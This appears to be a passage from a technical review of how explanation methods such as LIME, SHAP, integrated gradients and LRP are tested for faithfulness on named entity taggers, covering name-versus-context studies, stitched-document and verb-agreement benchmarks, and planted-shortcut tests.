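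Stability is still worth measuring. LIME chooses which words to mask at random, so two runs on the same record can produce different heatmaps. If they do, at least one heatmap misrepresents the tagger, which has not changed between runs. The survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) also warns that LIME's output can vary significantly between very similar inputs.

A doctor who fixes a typing error and sees the heatmap highlight a different word, while the tag stays the same, will probably stop trusting the tool. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measure how often the top token changes under realistic changes to the input.

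But a stable heatmap can be wrong every time. If software always coloured the entity's own tokens red and all other tokens white, its heatmaps would be perfectly stable for a given set of tags, whatever the tagger relied on. A faithful heatmap has to change if a small change to the text makes the tagger rely on a different word.

### The fused heatmap and its "robustness"

Li and colleagues average the three stability measures into a score S and the three boundary measures into a score B. They then set LIME's share of the fused heatmap to

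α = ½ · S_LIME / (S_LIME + S_SHAP) + ½ · B_LIME / (B_LIME + B_SHAP)

and give SHAP the remaining 1 − α. With the averages in the table, α is about 0.48, so the fused heatmap would be almost a plain average of the two, though the shares may differ more in individual texts. The fused scores also lose SHAP's local accuracy, because LIME's scores have a different total.

This table compares the results:

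| Measure | Adaptive fusion | Fixed-weight fusion | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Robustness" | 0.9924 | 0.9878 | 0.9918 | 0.9771 |
| Boundary strength ratio | 1.0033 | 0.9989 | 0.9951 | 0.6518 |

To measure robustness, Li and colleagues add random noise to the finished scores and calculate the rank correlation between the scores with and without noise. They interpret the high correlations as stability under input variations, but the calculation doesn't change the input or rerun the tagger or the explanation method.

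The figure reflects how far apart the scores are. Noise of about 0.01 would not change the order of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.06, but it would often reorder ten tokens with scores between 0.01 and 0.02. Even a heatmap of random numbers would do very well if the numbers were far enough apart. Li and colleagues describe LIME's scores as smoother and more evenly distributed than SHAP's, which alone could explain LIME's lower figure. The adaptive method's figure is 0.0006 higher than SHAP's.

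### Should the first and last tokens be darker?

The boundary strength ratio divides the median absolute score of boundary tokens by that of the other tokens, and Li and colleagues define a ratio of 1 as equal importance. The adaptive method's ratio of 1.0033 means the median score of boundary tokens is only 0.33% higher, a difference no reader could see on a heatmap. LIME's ratio of 0.65 is also hard to reconcile with the earlier table, where its boundary tokens have a higher average weight than inner tokens. A few boundary tokens with very high scores could produce both results, or the two calculations may use different sets of non-boundary tokens.

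Another problem with the boundary scores in the earlier table is that the method deliberately increases the weights of boundary tokens in both the LIME and the SHAP scores. If the boundary scores were calculated after this increase, they partly measure the adjustment. The order is unclear because the definition of the first boundary score refers to original weights.

The share of weight on boundary tokens also depends on entity length. The Chinese term for atopic dermatitis, 特应性皮炎, has five characters. If each character is a token and all five have equal weights, the first and last get 0.40 of the total. In a three-character name they would get 0.67, and in a two-character name they would get 1 whatever the weights, because both characters are boundary tokens. Without the entity lengths, we can't tell whether SHAP's 0.681 is more than an even spread would give. SHAP does put a larger share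 on boundary tokens than LIME, assuming both explained the same entities.

Li and colleagues argue that the final character of a Chinese medical term often carries more of the meaning, and they report that the fused heatmap keeps SHAP's high scores there. In 特应性皮炎, the last character means "inflammation", so it is a reasonable clue to the disease tag. This is a reason for the heatmap to darken the last character, but not the first. In the Turkish stadium example, the last word showed that the name was a place, while the first word, "Ali", suggested a person. A heatmap would still get a higher boundary score for colouring both words.

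More importantly, a tagger may find the edge of a name from the words outside it, and a faithful heatmap would then colour those words. The boundary scores measure how well a heatmap agrees with what the researchers expect to matter, so they test plausibility.

None of the experiments tests whether masking the highlighted tokens changes the tag. Ye and colleagues show why such checks matter. Their question-answering model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries, and integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in both descriptions. When the researchers replaced either or both of these words with "romance", the model still answered "yes". The heatmap was plausible but misleading about how the model would behave. The masking test suggested above for "CVE-" would work equally well for the final character of disease names.

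### Training a tagger with explanations

Li and colleagues also want explanations to improve the tagger itself. During training they run the tagger on each text x and on a slightly altered copy x̃, and minimise

L = L_CRF + λ₁ ‖E(x) − E(x̃)‖ + λ₂ L_boundary + λ₃ ‖e − ẽ‖²

The first term is the ordinary training loss of a tagger with a CRF layer. The second penalises changes in the explanation E, the third concerns entity boundaries, and the fourth penalises changes in the tag scores e that the encoder passes to the CRF layer.

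In the paper's text, the explanations used in training are the fused LIME and SHAP scores, but the published algorithm sets E(x) to the model's attention and uses neither LIME nor SHAP. Attention certainly takes less computation. With 1,000 masked copies per sample, calculating LIME scores for the whole dataset in each of the 100 rounds of training would take about 122 million runs of the tagger. Only the second term involves an explanation, since the boundary term uses the text, the correct tags and the tag scores.

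F1 rose for all five taggers they tried:

| Tagger | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 50.07 | 50.08 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-BiLSTM-CRF | 81.01 | 81.42 | 0.41 |
| MacBERT-CRF | 83.67 | 83.79 | 0.12 |
| FLERT | 84.14 | 84.20 | 0.06 |
| BERT-BiLSTM-CRF | 84.19 | 84.22 | 0.03 |

Li and colleagues call the gains modest but stable. Five gains out of five are mild evidence of a real effect, since five coin tosses would all come up heads only one time in 32. But Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the gains are tiny. If the test set held a tenth of the entities, one more correct entity would add about 0.18 points, and four of the five gains are smaller than that.

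They also removed the added terms one by one from the tagger with the largest gain. Without the explanation term, F1 fell from 81.42 to 81.06. When they also removed the boundary term, F1 rose to 81.11, although they write that removing two terms lowers performance further. Adding only the explanation term gave an F1 of 81.10, 0.09 above ordinary training. Adding only the term that penalises changes in the tag scores, which uses no explanation, raised F1 by 0.10.

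A higher F1 would not show that the heatmaps had become more faithful. The explanation term rewards attention that stays the same when the text changes slightly, and a network could achieve this by spreading its attention evenly over all the words. Li and colleagues do not compare a tagger's LIME or SHAP heatmaps before and after the new training, so we don't know whether these became more stable.

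## Names or context: what entity taggers rely on, measured without heatmaps

Researchers can also study what a tagger relies on without scoring individual words, by hiding the names or the surrounding text throughout a dataset and counting how many tags are still correct. Agarwal and colleagues did this with two kinds of tagger and found that performance comes mostly from the names themselves, though context has some influence.

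### Taggers that see only the word or only the context

One tagger is a BiLSTM-CRF, which combines a CRF layer with two LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions. Its inputs are published word vectors from GloVe. The other is the large version of BERT.

The simplest word-only tagger is a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. Another applies logistic regression to the word's GloVe vector, and a third adds a CRF layer. For BERT, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a separate tagger on single words.

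Hiding the word from a context-only tagger takes more care. In "Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit", the LSTM states at "Ford" contain information about "Ford", so the context-only BiLSTM uses the left-to-right state at "at" and the right-to-left state at "in". Neither LSTM has reached "Ford" at those points. Agarwal and colleagues trained this version separately.

BERT mixes information from all the words in every layer, so it has no equivalent states. Agarwal and colleagues instead took the full tagger and, only at test time, replaced one word at a time in its input with a meaningless reserved token. Context-only BERT is therefore the same network as full BERT with a different input.

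They tested on two English news datasets, CoNLL-2003 and MUC-6, and on Wikipedia text. For Wikipedia, they used the taggers trained on CoNLL-2003. The table gives token-level F1.

| Tagger and input | CoNLL-2003 | MUC-6 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, full sentence | 91.0 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| Lookup table, word only | 67.7 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Logistic regression, word only | 77.2 | 73.4 | 53.4 |
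| Fine-tuned GloVe vectors with CRF | 79.0 | 79.5 | 53.1 |
| LSTM-CRF, left context only | 50.8 | 64.7 | 28.4 |
| LSTM-CRF, right context only | 56.6 | 59.2 | 29.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, context on both sides | 59.8 | 61.1 | 30.2 |
| BERT, full sentence | 92.5 | 96.7 | 75.2 |
| BERT, word only | 80.3 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| BERT, context only | 51.6 | 73.5 | 52.2 |

Even the lookup table beats all the LSTM taggers that see only context, partly because 64.6% of the entity tokens in the CoNLL-2003 test set also occur in the training set. The word-only version of BERT leads by 28.7 points on CoNLL-2003 but by only 3.0 on MUC-6 and 5.8 on Wikipedia, so the advantage of names over context depends on the data as well as the tagger.

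The useful context is also often specific to the dataset. About 32% of organisations in the CoNLL-2003 test set appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", and 35% of persons in the MUC-6 test set follow a title such as "Mr.". A faithful heatmap for a football team might well highlight the number of goals, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise.

The context-only figures have two weaknesses. First, these taggers hide only the token they are labelling. When they label "Maria" in "Maria Lopez", "Lopez" is still visible, so part of the evidence counted as context comes from the name.

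The other weakness, unfamiliar mask tokens, affects only BERT here. On Wikipedia, hiding the word cut precision from 75.4 to 39.7, while recall rose slightly from 75.1 to 76.2. The tagger predicted about 1.9 times as many entity tokens as the text contained. It may tend to treat the mask token as a name.

### Gates for the word and the context

Agarwal and colleagues also built a BiLSTM-CRF with one vector for the word and one for its context, each multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. For correctly labelled entity tokens, the context gate averaged 0.906 and the word gate 0.831. For wrongly labelled ones, the context gate had the same average, but the word gate averaged only 0.651. They conclude that taggers rely too much on the word.

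This is weaker evidence than the F1 scores. The context gate is higher in both cases, and a gate's value doesn't measure the size of the vector it scales. The word gate may also fall because the name is unfamiliar, and unfamiliar names are harder to label anyway.

### What people can infer from context

Agarwal and colleagues then gave people the context-only task. Three annotators saw each CoNLL-2003 sentence with one word missing and chose among person, organisation, location, miscellaneous and no entity. They could select several options, and the option with the most votes counted as their answer.

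People were right in 17 of the 20 cases the context-only BiLSTM had gotten right, but in only 47 of the 200 it had gotten wrong. In 111 of those 200 the majority chose a wrong label, and in 42 there was no majority. If these rates held for all entity tokens in the test set, people could infer the type of a little over half of them from context. This estimate is rough because one sample had only 20 cases and both included words that aren't names.

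Sometimes the context was misleading. People expected a place after "restaurant owners in", and so did the context-only BiLSTM and BERT, but the missing word was "October". For the first word of "Celta Vigo", in a row of a football league table, the BiLSTM correctly predicted an organisation, but people saw no entity.

Context-only BERT was right in 65.9% of the 47 cases that people got right, and in 49.3% of the 153 that they didn't. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that taggers and people use different clues. People are therefore poor judges of which context words a heatmap should highlight.

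When people saw only the missing word, they labelled 132 of the same 200 correctly, compared with 47 from context. This comparison favours names because Agarwal and colleagues had chosen sentences where context had failed.

### What the full tagger used

Like the taggers that Güngör and colleagues retrained, a separately trained variant shows what a tagger can learn from one source of evidence, but not what evidence the full tagger used in a particular sentence.

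On CoNLL-2003, word-only BERT labels 80.5% of entity tokens correctly and context-only BERT labels 64.1% correctly. These figures add up to 144.6%, so either source alone is enough for at least 44.6% of entity tokens. The full tagger could be using the name, the context or both, and we can't determine which from the F1 scores.

Context-only BERT is more informative because it is the full tagger with a word hidden, as in leave-one-out scoring. Full BERT labels 93.1% of entity tokens correctly and context-only BERT labels 64.1%, so hiding the token must remove the correct tag for at least 29.0% of entity tokens. Those tokens would get high leave-one-out scores. The other tokens' scores could be anything from high to negative, because a tag can stay the same even when its probability falls sharply.

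### Dark names and pale context

If a tagger relies mostly on the name, a faithful heatmap will often be dark on the labelled token and pale elsewhere. Such a heatmap is accurate but not very informative. For "Romanov", it doesn't show whether the tagger memorised the surname, recognised the ending "-ov" or responded to the capital letter. A developer could test these possibilities by writing the name in lower case or replacing it with an invented surname ending in "-ov".

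A developer could also leave the labelled token uncoloured and rescale the other scores, which would make the context easier to see. But a word with a score of 0.02 might then look decisive.

Strongly coloured context words are more suspect. If the tagger had memorised the name, a red "abdicated" or AllenNLP's "in downtown" would be a plausible but wrong explanation of the prediction. The averages don't prove that a particular heatmap is wrong, though, since some predictions depend on context.

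A faithful heatmap also shouldn't always give the name a positive score. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the F1 of a hypothetical system that picks the correct answer whenever full, word-only or context-only BERT predicts it. It reached 90.1 on Wikipedia, against 75.2 for full BERT. Some of this gain is luck, because three guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one. But they also found cases where BERT was wrong with the name visible and right with it hidden. In such cases, a heatmap for the correct tag should show the name in blue, for a negative score.

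### Swapping names

A name swap keeps the sentence natural, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar mask tokens. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020), an earlier paper by the same team, replaced names in existing datasets with names from various countries and kept the rest of the text. According to *RockNER* (2021), which automates similar changes, taggers did worse on names from certain countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of software for detecting personal data, interprets such results as evidence that taggers rely on memorised names. Unfamiliar spelling patterns could also explain the results, but in either case the context was not enough to make up for the change of name.

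*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) tested taggers on sentences where the context contradicts the usual meaning of a name. The test set contains 5,275 real sentences from Wikipedia, such as one about Obama, a city in Japan. In each sentence, a widely used tagger was confidently wrong and a simple context-only tagger was right. A control set used the same names in their expected sense, such as Obama the president.

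| Tagger trained on CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2003 test | Conflicting sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair-LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo-LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT-LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |
| BERT-large with modified training | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

Flair and ELMo, like BERT, supply word vectors that already reflect the sentence. The LSTM taggers still followed the name in most conflicts, while fine-tuned BERT usually followed the context. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute this difference to BERT's original training on filling in hidden words. When they kept BERT's embeddings but randomized its other weights before fine-tuning, its score fell to the level of the LSTM taggers.

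These scores don't show how often taggers ignore context in ordinary text, because Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences that another tagger had mislabeled. A cruder test swaps names at random across types, and BERT-large scored only 25.5 on it. But in "James won the league", only the name shows that the winner is a person. If a place name replaces "James", a tagger that doesn't label it a person hasn't necessarily misread the context.

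The last row of the table combines three changes to training: masking some of the names, adding learned noise to the embeddings of names, and freezing the lower half of BERT. The ordinary and modified BERT-large taggers have almost the same F1 on CoNLL-2003 but differ by 14 points on the conflicting sentences. A faithful heatmap method should therefore give context more weight for the modified tagger. Ghaddar and colleagues checked only attention. In the last two layers of the ordinary tagger, almost all of the 16 attention heads (parallel attention calculations) gave their highest weight to the name, while fewer did so in the modified tagger.

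### Have newer models moved towards context?

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on Wikipedia sentences after replacing names with ones from under-represented regions. The F1 for a sentence changed by 25.8 points on average, more than twice as much as with any other type of change. The average was 25.1 for BERT and 22.0 for GPT-5. However, these averages count improvements as well as losses, and in most cases the new names were easier to recognise. The test also replaced some common nouns. The results show that current models are still sensitive to the choice of names, but not that unfamiliar names are generally harder for them to recognise.

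*Padārtha* (Sarkar, Ray and colleagues, 2026) uses the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, to compare names that occur in the training data with names that don't. The table gives the percentage of entities for which each model got both the boundaries and the type right, with five broad types to choose from.

| Model | Names seen in training | Unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, a fine-tuned encoder like BERT | 80.6 | 24.0 |
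| Gemma-4-12B, a fine-tuned language model | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given five examples in the prompt | 86.3 | 67.2 |

Sarkar and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned models' large gaps to memorisation. Some of the gap probably has another cause, because Gemini also scored 19 points lower on unseen names without any fine-tuning on this data. Rare names may be harder to label. But when a name had several meanings and the sentence called for a less common one, the fine-tuned models gave a wrong label about as often as the correct one, or more often.

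They also trained separate classifiers on the name alone and on the context alone. The context helped predict the entity type, but the name was, on average, worse than no input. This reverses the result of Agarwal and colleagues, probably because half of the names in the test set don't occur in the training data. It also shows that the evidence available to a tagger can differ from the evidence it uses, since the fine-tuned taggers did badly without a familiar name even though the context was more informative.

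Gemini's better results on names that were not in the fine-tuned taggers' training data may come from better use of context, or from those names being in Gemini's own training data. The epic is publicly available, and Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini may have been trained on it.

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) conclude that fine-tuned language models don't rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. When they replaced labels such as ORG with arbitrary letters such as A, average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points. But they didn't change the names in the text. A model that has memorised that Ford is a company, and doesn't use the rest of the sentence, would still pass this test after learning that A means organisation.

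Fine-tuned BERT taggers clearly rely more on context than LSTM taggers do, at least when the name and its context conflict. It is uncertain whether newer language models rely on context even more, because these tests don't separate better use of context from knowledge of more names.

### Extracting rules from taggers

Another approach is to look for a rule behind a tag. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2022) did this in *BTPK-based interpretable method for NER tasks based on Talmudic Public Announcement Logic* for a recurrent tagger that reads Chinese sentences in both directions. They split a sentence into groups of words, set the network's internal states to zero for one group at a time, and checked whether the tag changed.

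In their example, "I really like 'Hobbits', and movies like this", the tagger no longer labelled "Hobbits" as a video when the states for "movie" were zeroed. The resulting explanation is that "Hobbits" is a video name because "movie" appears later in the sentence. This is a form of leave-one-out with a yes-or-no result, so it finds context that is necessary for the tag. But the state at "movie" also carries information from neighbouring words, so zeroing it may remove more than that word. One example also can't establish a rule for other titles.

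Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built rule learning into recurrent taggers in *Interpretable named entity recognition via integrating logical rule learning with deep neural networks*. Their method, KDL, combines logical rules with knowledge about the labels. On the GEVIA dataset, it improved macro F1, which weights all entity types equally, by 1.15% to 3.57% over five other interpretable methods. They used causal reasoning in case studies to check that the explanations matched the tagger's decisions, and ran an experiment with people to study how the method helps them.

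The case studies, unlike the F1 gains, are relevant to faithfulness. Users may also benefit from an unfaithful explanation, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation. Because KDL is part of the tagger's design, KDL's rules can't show what an existing tagger without it relies on.

An earlier paper, *Weakly Supervised Named Entity Tagging with Learnable Logical Rules* (2021), describes a system that learns rules such as "a phrase between 'a patient with' and 'and' is a disease". In a user study, two people without medical knowledge and one biology expert judged the rules behind 100 labelled entities. The non-experts accepted the rules as explanations for 81% and 87% of the entities, and the expert for only 70%. These ratings measure how plausible the rules seemed. The rules assigned the labels, so they were the real reason for them even where the expert found them unconvincing.

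## Tests in which the relevant words are known in advance

If researchers already know which words decided a particular tag, they can check directly whether a heatmap highlights them. Hiding names or context across a whole dataset does not identify those words, because it shows only what a tagger relies on in general. Researchers have created cases in which the relevant words are known by joining texts from different classes, using a rule of grammar that makes one word decisive, and planting an artificial rule in the training data.

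*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. A faithful heatmap has to identify the features that influence the prediction, so each test needs some reason to believe that the model uses the words assumed to be relevant.

### Stitched documents

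In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of Yelp reviews and joined them in groups of ten. They did the same with posts from 20 newsgroups. A network then classified each mixture. If the predicted class was "electronics", the strongest evidence should be in a sentence from an electronics post, so an explanation method scored a hit when its highest-scoring word came from such a sentence.

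The design needs no human judgements of relevance, which would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Poerner and colleagues give the surname "Kolstad" as an example. It occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network can easily learn to associate it with electronics. LRP marked the name as relevant, but a human annotator did not.

They compared 20 versions of explanation methods on four recurrent networks and one convolutional network. Three of the methods are new here:

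- DeepLIFT resembles LRP but explains the difference between the input's score and a baseline's score.
- Decomposition measures what each word adds to a recurrent network's memory.
- LIMSSE, their own variant of LIME, fits its linear model to random snippets of one to six consecutive words.

### Predicting a verb's number

In their other test, a recurrent network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural "are" depends on "children" and not on the nearer noun "telescope". A method scores a hit if the word it ranks as most relevant is the verb's subject.

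This test is closer to entity tagging, because the network makes a prediction for one position and the evidence is a word elsewhere in the sentence. But a tagger sees the name it labels and this network never sees the verb, so the test resembles tagging a name from only the words to its left. It therefore can't show whether a method divides relevance correctly between a name and its context.

These are the hit rates for the LSTM, counting only correct predictions in the verb test:

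| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Decomposition | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Masking one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Gradient norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
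| Last word before the verb | | | 0.66 |

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent across tests and networks. LIMSSE did best on stitched documents overall, but in the verb test it was no better than always choosing the last word. Its snippets are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. The gradient norm was the worst method on the LSTM and did no better than chance on the stitched documents. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to the norm having no sign, so it can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. But on the convolutional network, the gradient norm reached 0.79 for newsgroups.

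The tests also covered cases where the network predicted the wrong grammatical number. The most relevant word should then be a noun with the predicted number, such as "editors" in "the link provided by the editors above". Decomposition ranked such a noun first in 57% of the LSTM's errors and LRP in 52%, while a word picked at random would be such a noun in 12%. When the prediction was correct, both methods ranked a noun with the predicted number first in over 90% of cases. This drop matters because developers consult heatmaps mainly to understand errors, though some errors may have had causes other than a misleading noun.

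The expected answer is sometimes wrong. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but a method that highlights it gets no hit. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than absolute scores.

### The verb test on newer models

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) repeated the verb test on transformers, using about 29,000 examples. The target score was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table gives the share of examples in which the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

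| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit adds up what each layer contributes to the logit and traces the attention layers' share back to the input tokens. It was the best method for GPT-2, while AttnLRP was the best for Llama. AttnLRP tied for best with the simple gradient norm on BERT, which is the relevant result for a developer with a BERT tagger. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the results differ so much between models with similar components.

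They also found a mistake in an earlier benchmark, which took the first subject in the sentence as the answer even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's average score on GPT-2 small, which is based on how high the subject ranked, from about 0.60 to 0.81.

### Planted shortcuts

Neither stitched documents nor grammar can prove that a network used the expected words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, deal with this by teaching the model a rule of their own. They took two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, added 20% more examples containing invented tokens, and set the labels of these examples by one of three rules:

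- single token: #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1;
- token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present;
- ordered pair: both #0 and #1 are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

For the two rules that need a pair of tokens, they also inserted single invented tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels. This makes the model less likely to treat any invented token as a signal.

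Two checks show that the models learned the rule. On new texts that all contained the planted tokens, the LSTMs averaged 99.95% accuracy and the BERT models 99.91%. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so the other words did not help predict the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

A good heatmap should then rank the planted tokens highest. The table gives precision on SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences. Precision is the share of planted tokens in the top position for the single-token rule, or in the top two positions for the other rules.

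| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
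| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The ranking nearly reverses between the two models. The gradient norm is the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on the two-token rules. A method's success on the single-token rule is also a poor guide to its performance on harder rules. With the LSTM on long film reviews, gradient times input always found the single token, but its precision for a token in context was only 0.35. A reader would have had to go through 212 words on average to find both tokens.

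The verb test on BERT led to the same conclusion about gradient times input. BERT's design may explain this result. BERT rescales each token's embedding to a standard size before the first layer, so making an embedding slightly longer or shorter has almost no effect. Gradient times input measures the effect of exactly that change. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests.

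Small choices in configuration made large differences:

- Averaging the slopes within each embedding instead of taking their norm cut the gradient method's precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.
- For the single-token rule in long film reviews, integrated gradients on BERT scored 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens.
- In toxic comments, integrated gradients with the mask baseline scored about 0.7 when the target was the logit and less than 0.3 when it was the probability.
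- LIME on BERT rose from 0.67 to 0.98 on toxic comments when it used 1,000 altered copies instead of 100. Going to 3,000 helped little.

LIME usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token rather than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT sees unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but not mask tokens. The same concern about unfamiliar inputs applies to leave-one-out scores. Every result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

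Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that when an explanation misses the expected features, either the explanation or the model may be at fault. The accuracy check in the token-in-context test could not rule out a faulty model, because every text it used contained the third token. A model that ignored that token and looked only at #0 or #1 would also have scored 100%, and a faithful heatmap would then have a precision of about 0.5, like the gradient norm on the LSTM. LIME's precision of 0.84 on the same network makes this unlikely, because LIME must have ranked both tokens in the top two in at least 68% of texts. Testing the model on texts with #0 or #1 but without the third token would have settled the question.

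### TextFocus

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) applied the stitched design to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each input joined four texts, or two for long film reviews, and half of them came from the class to be explained. The test used only texts that the model had labelled correctly when given each one separately.

Their score uses the whole heatmap instead of only the top word. Positive relevance should appear in texts from the target class and negative relevance in the others. Suppose that, after adjusting for length, the target texts have 0.6 positive and 0.1 negative relevance, and the other texts have 0.1 positive and 0.2 negative. The correctly placed relevance is 0.6 + 0.2 out of a total of 1.0, so the score is 0.8. Random relevance scores about 0.5.

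| Method | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (whole reviews) | Emotion (tweets, six classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods (gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientShap) scored around 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients is the best method overall, considering both faithfulness and computing requirements.

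The poor result for the gradient is consistent with the planted-shortcut test, where averaging the slopes, as Mariotti and colleagues did, also failed. The strong result for integrated gradients is more surprising. Mariotti and colleagues used the unknown-word token as the baseline, which Bastings and colleagues did not try on BERT. TextFocus is also less demanding, since a heatmap can get a perfect score by colouring the right sentence, even if it colours the wrong words in it. An entity tagger's input is often just one sentence, so its users need to know which words in it were relevant.

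*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) extends the stitched design to models that generate text. It joins passages from two question-answering datasets and checks whether the scores for the answer's first token fall on the evidence in the second passage. People marked that evidence, so the test partly measures plausibility.

### How to plant a rule in an entity tagger

Nobody appears to have published a planted-rule test for entity taggers. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) leaves faithfulness tests on sequence labelling, which includes entity tagging, to future work. *AutoTriggER* (2021) scores the phrases around a name by hiding them, but in ordinary sentences, where the relevant words are not known in advance.

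The method of Bastings and colleagues would need only a few changes. Suppose the invented word "zorp" turns organisations into locations:

1. Copy some training sentences that contain an organisation, insert "zorp" outside the names, and change the organisation's tags from ORG to LOC.
2. Insert another invented word, "blick", into other copies without changing any tags. Also add "zorp" to sentences without organisations, again leaving the tags alone.
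3. Train one tagger on all of this data and an ordinary tagger on the original data.
4. Run both taggers on three versions of each new sentence.

The results should look like this:

| Sentence | Tag of "Ford", planted tagger | Tag of "Ford", ordinary tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit blick | B-ORG | B-ORG |
| Maria Lopez works at Ford in Detroit zorp | B-LOC | B-ORG |

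The word "blick" is the control. If "zorp" changes the tag in nearly every sentence and "blick" almost never does, the planted tagger must be using "zorp" and not just reacting to a strange word. "Zorp" has no such effect on the ordinary tagger, which lacks the planted rule. The name and "works at" still point to an organisation, so "zorp" has to outweigh them. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the planted rule contradicted the original label, and their results hardly changed.

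The best target would be the B-LOC score minus the B-ORG score at "Ford". If the target were the B-LOC score alone, a faithful heatmap might also colour "Ford" strongly, because the tagger has to recognise a name before it can apply the rule. "Ford" may matter even when the target is the difference, so the test should check whether "zorp" has the highest positive relevance score among the context tokens. It should also compare the relevance score of "zorp" with that of "blick" in the same position.

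"Detroit" allows a further check that isn't possible in text classification. It is a location with or without "zorp", so if the tagger's score for "Detroit" also stays the same, the heatmap for "Detroit" should leave "zorp" nearly white. A method that colours "zorp" for every name in the sentence would detect that the word is influential but not show which tag it influenced.

### Does success carry over to natural evidence?

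Planted tokens are rare and decisive, whereas natural evidence is usually spread over several words and partly redundant. A method such as leave-one-out could therefore easily find "zorp" and still miss natural clues. Precision drops when two tokens are planted instead of one, which suggests that many methods would do even worse on evidence spread over a whole sentence.

Failure on a planted rule is more informative than success. If a method can't find the one word that changes a tag, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. But a planted rule can be unfairly hard for gradient methods when their target is the probability, because the rule makes the model almost certain of its prediction. These methods may do better on less certain predictions.

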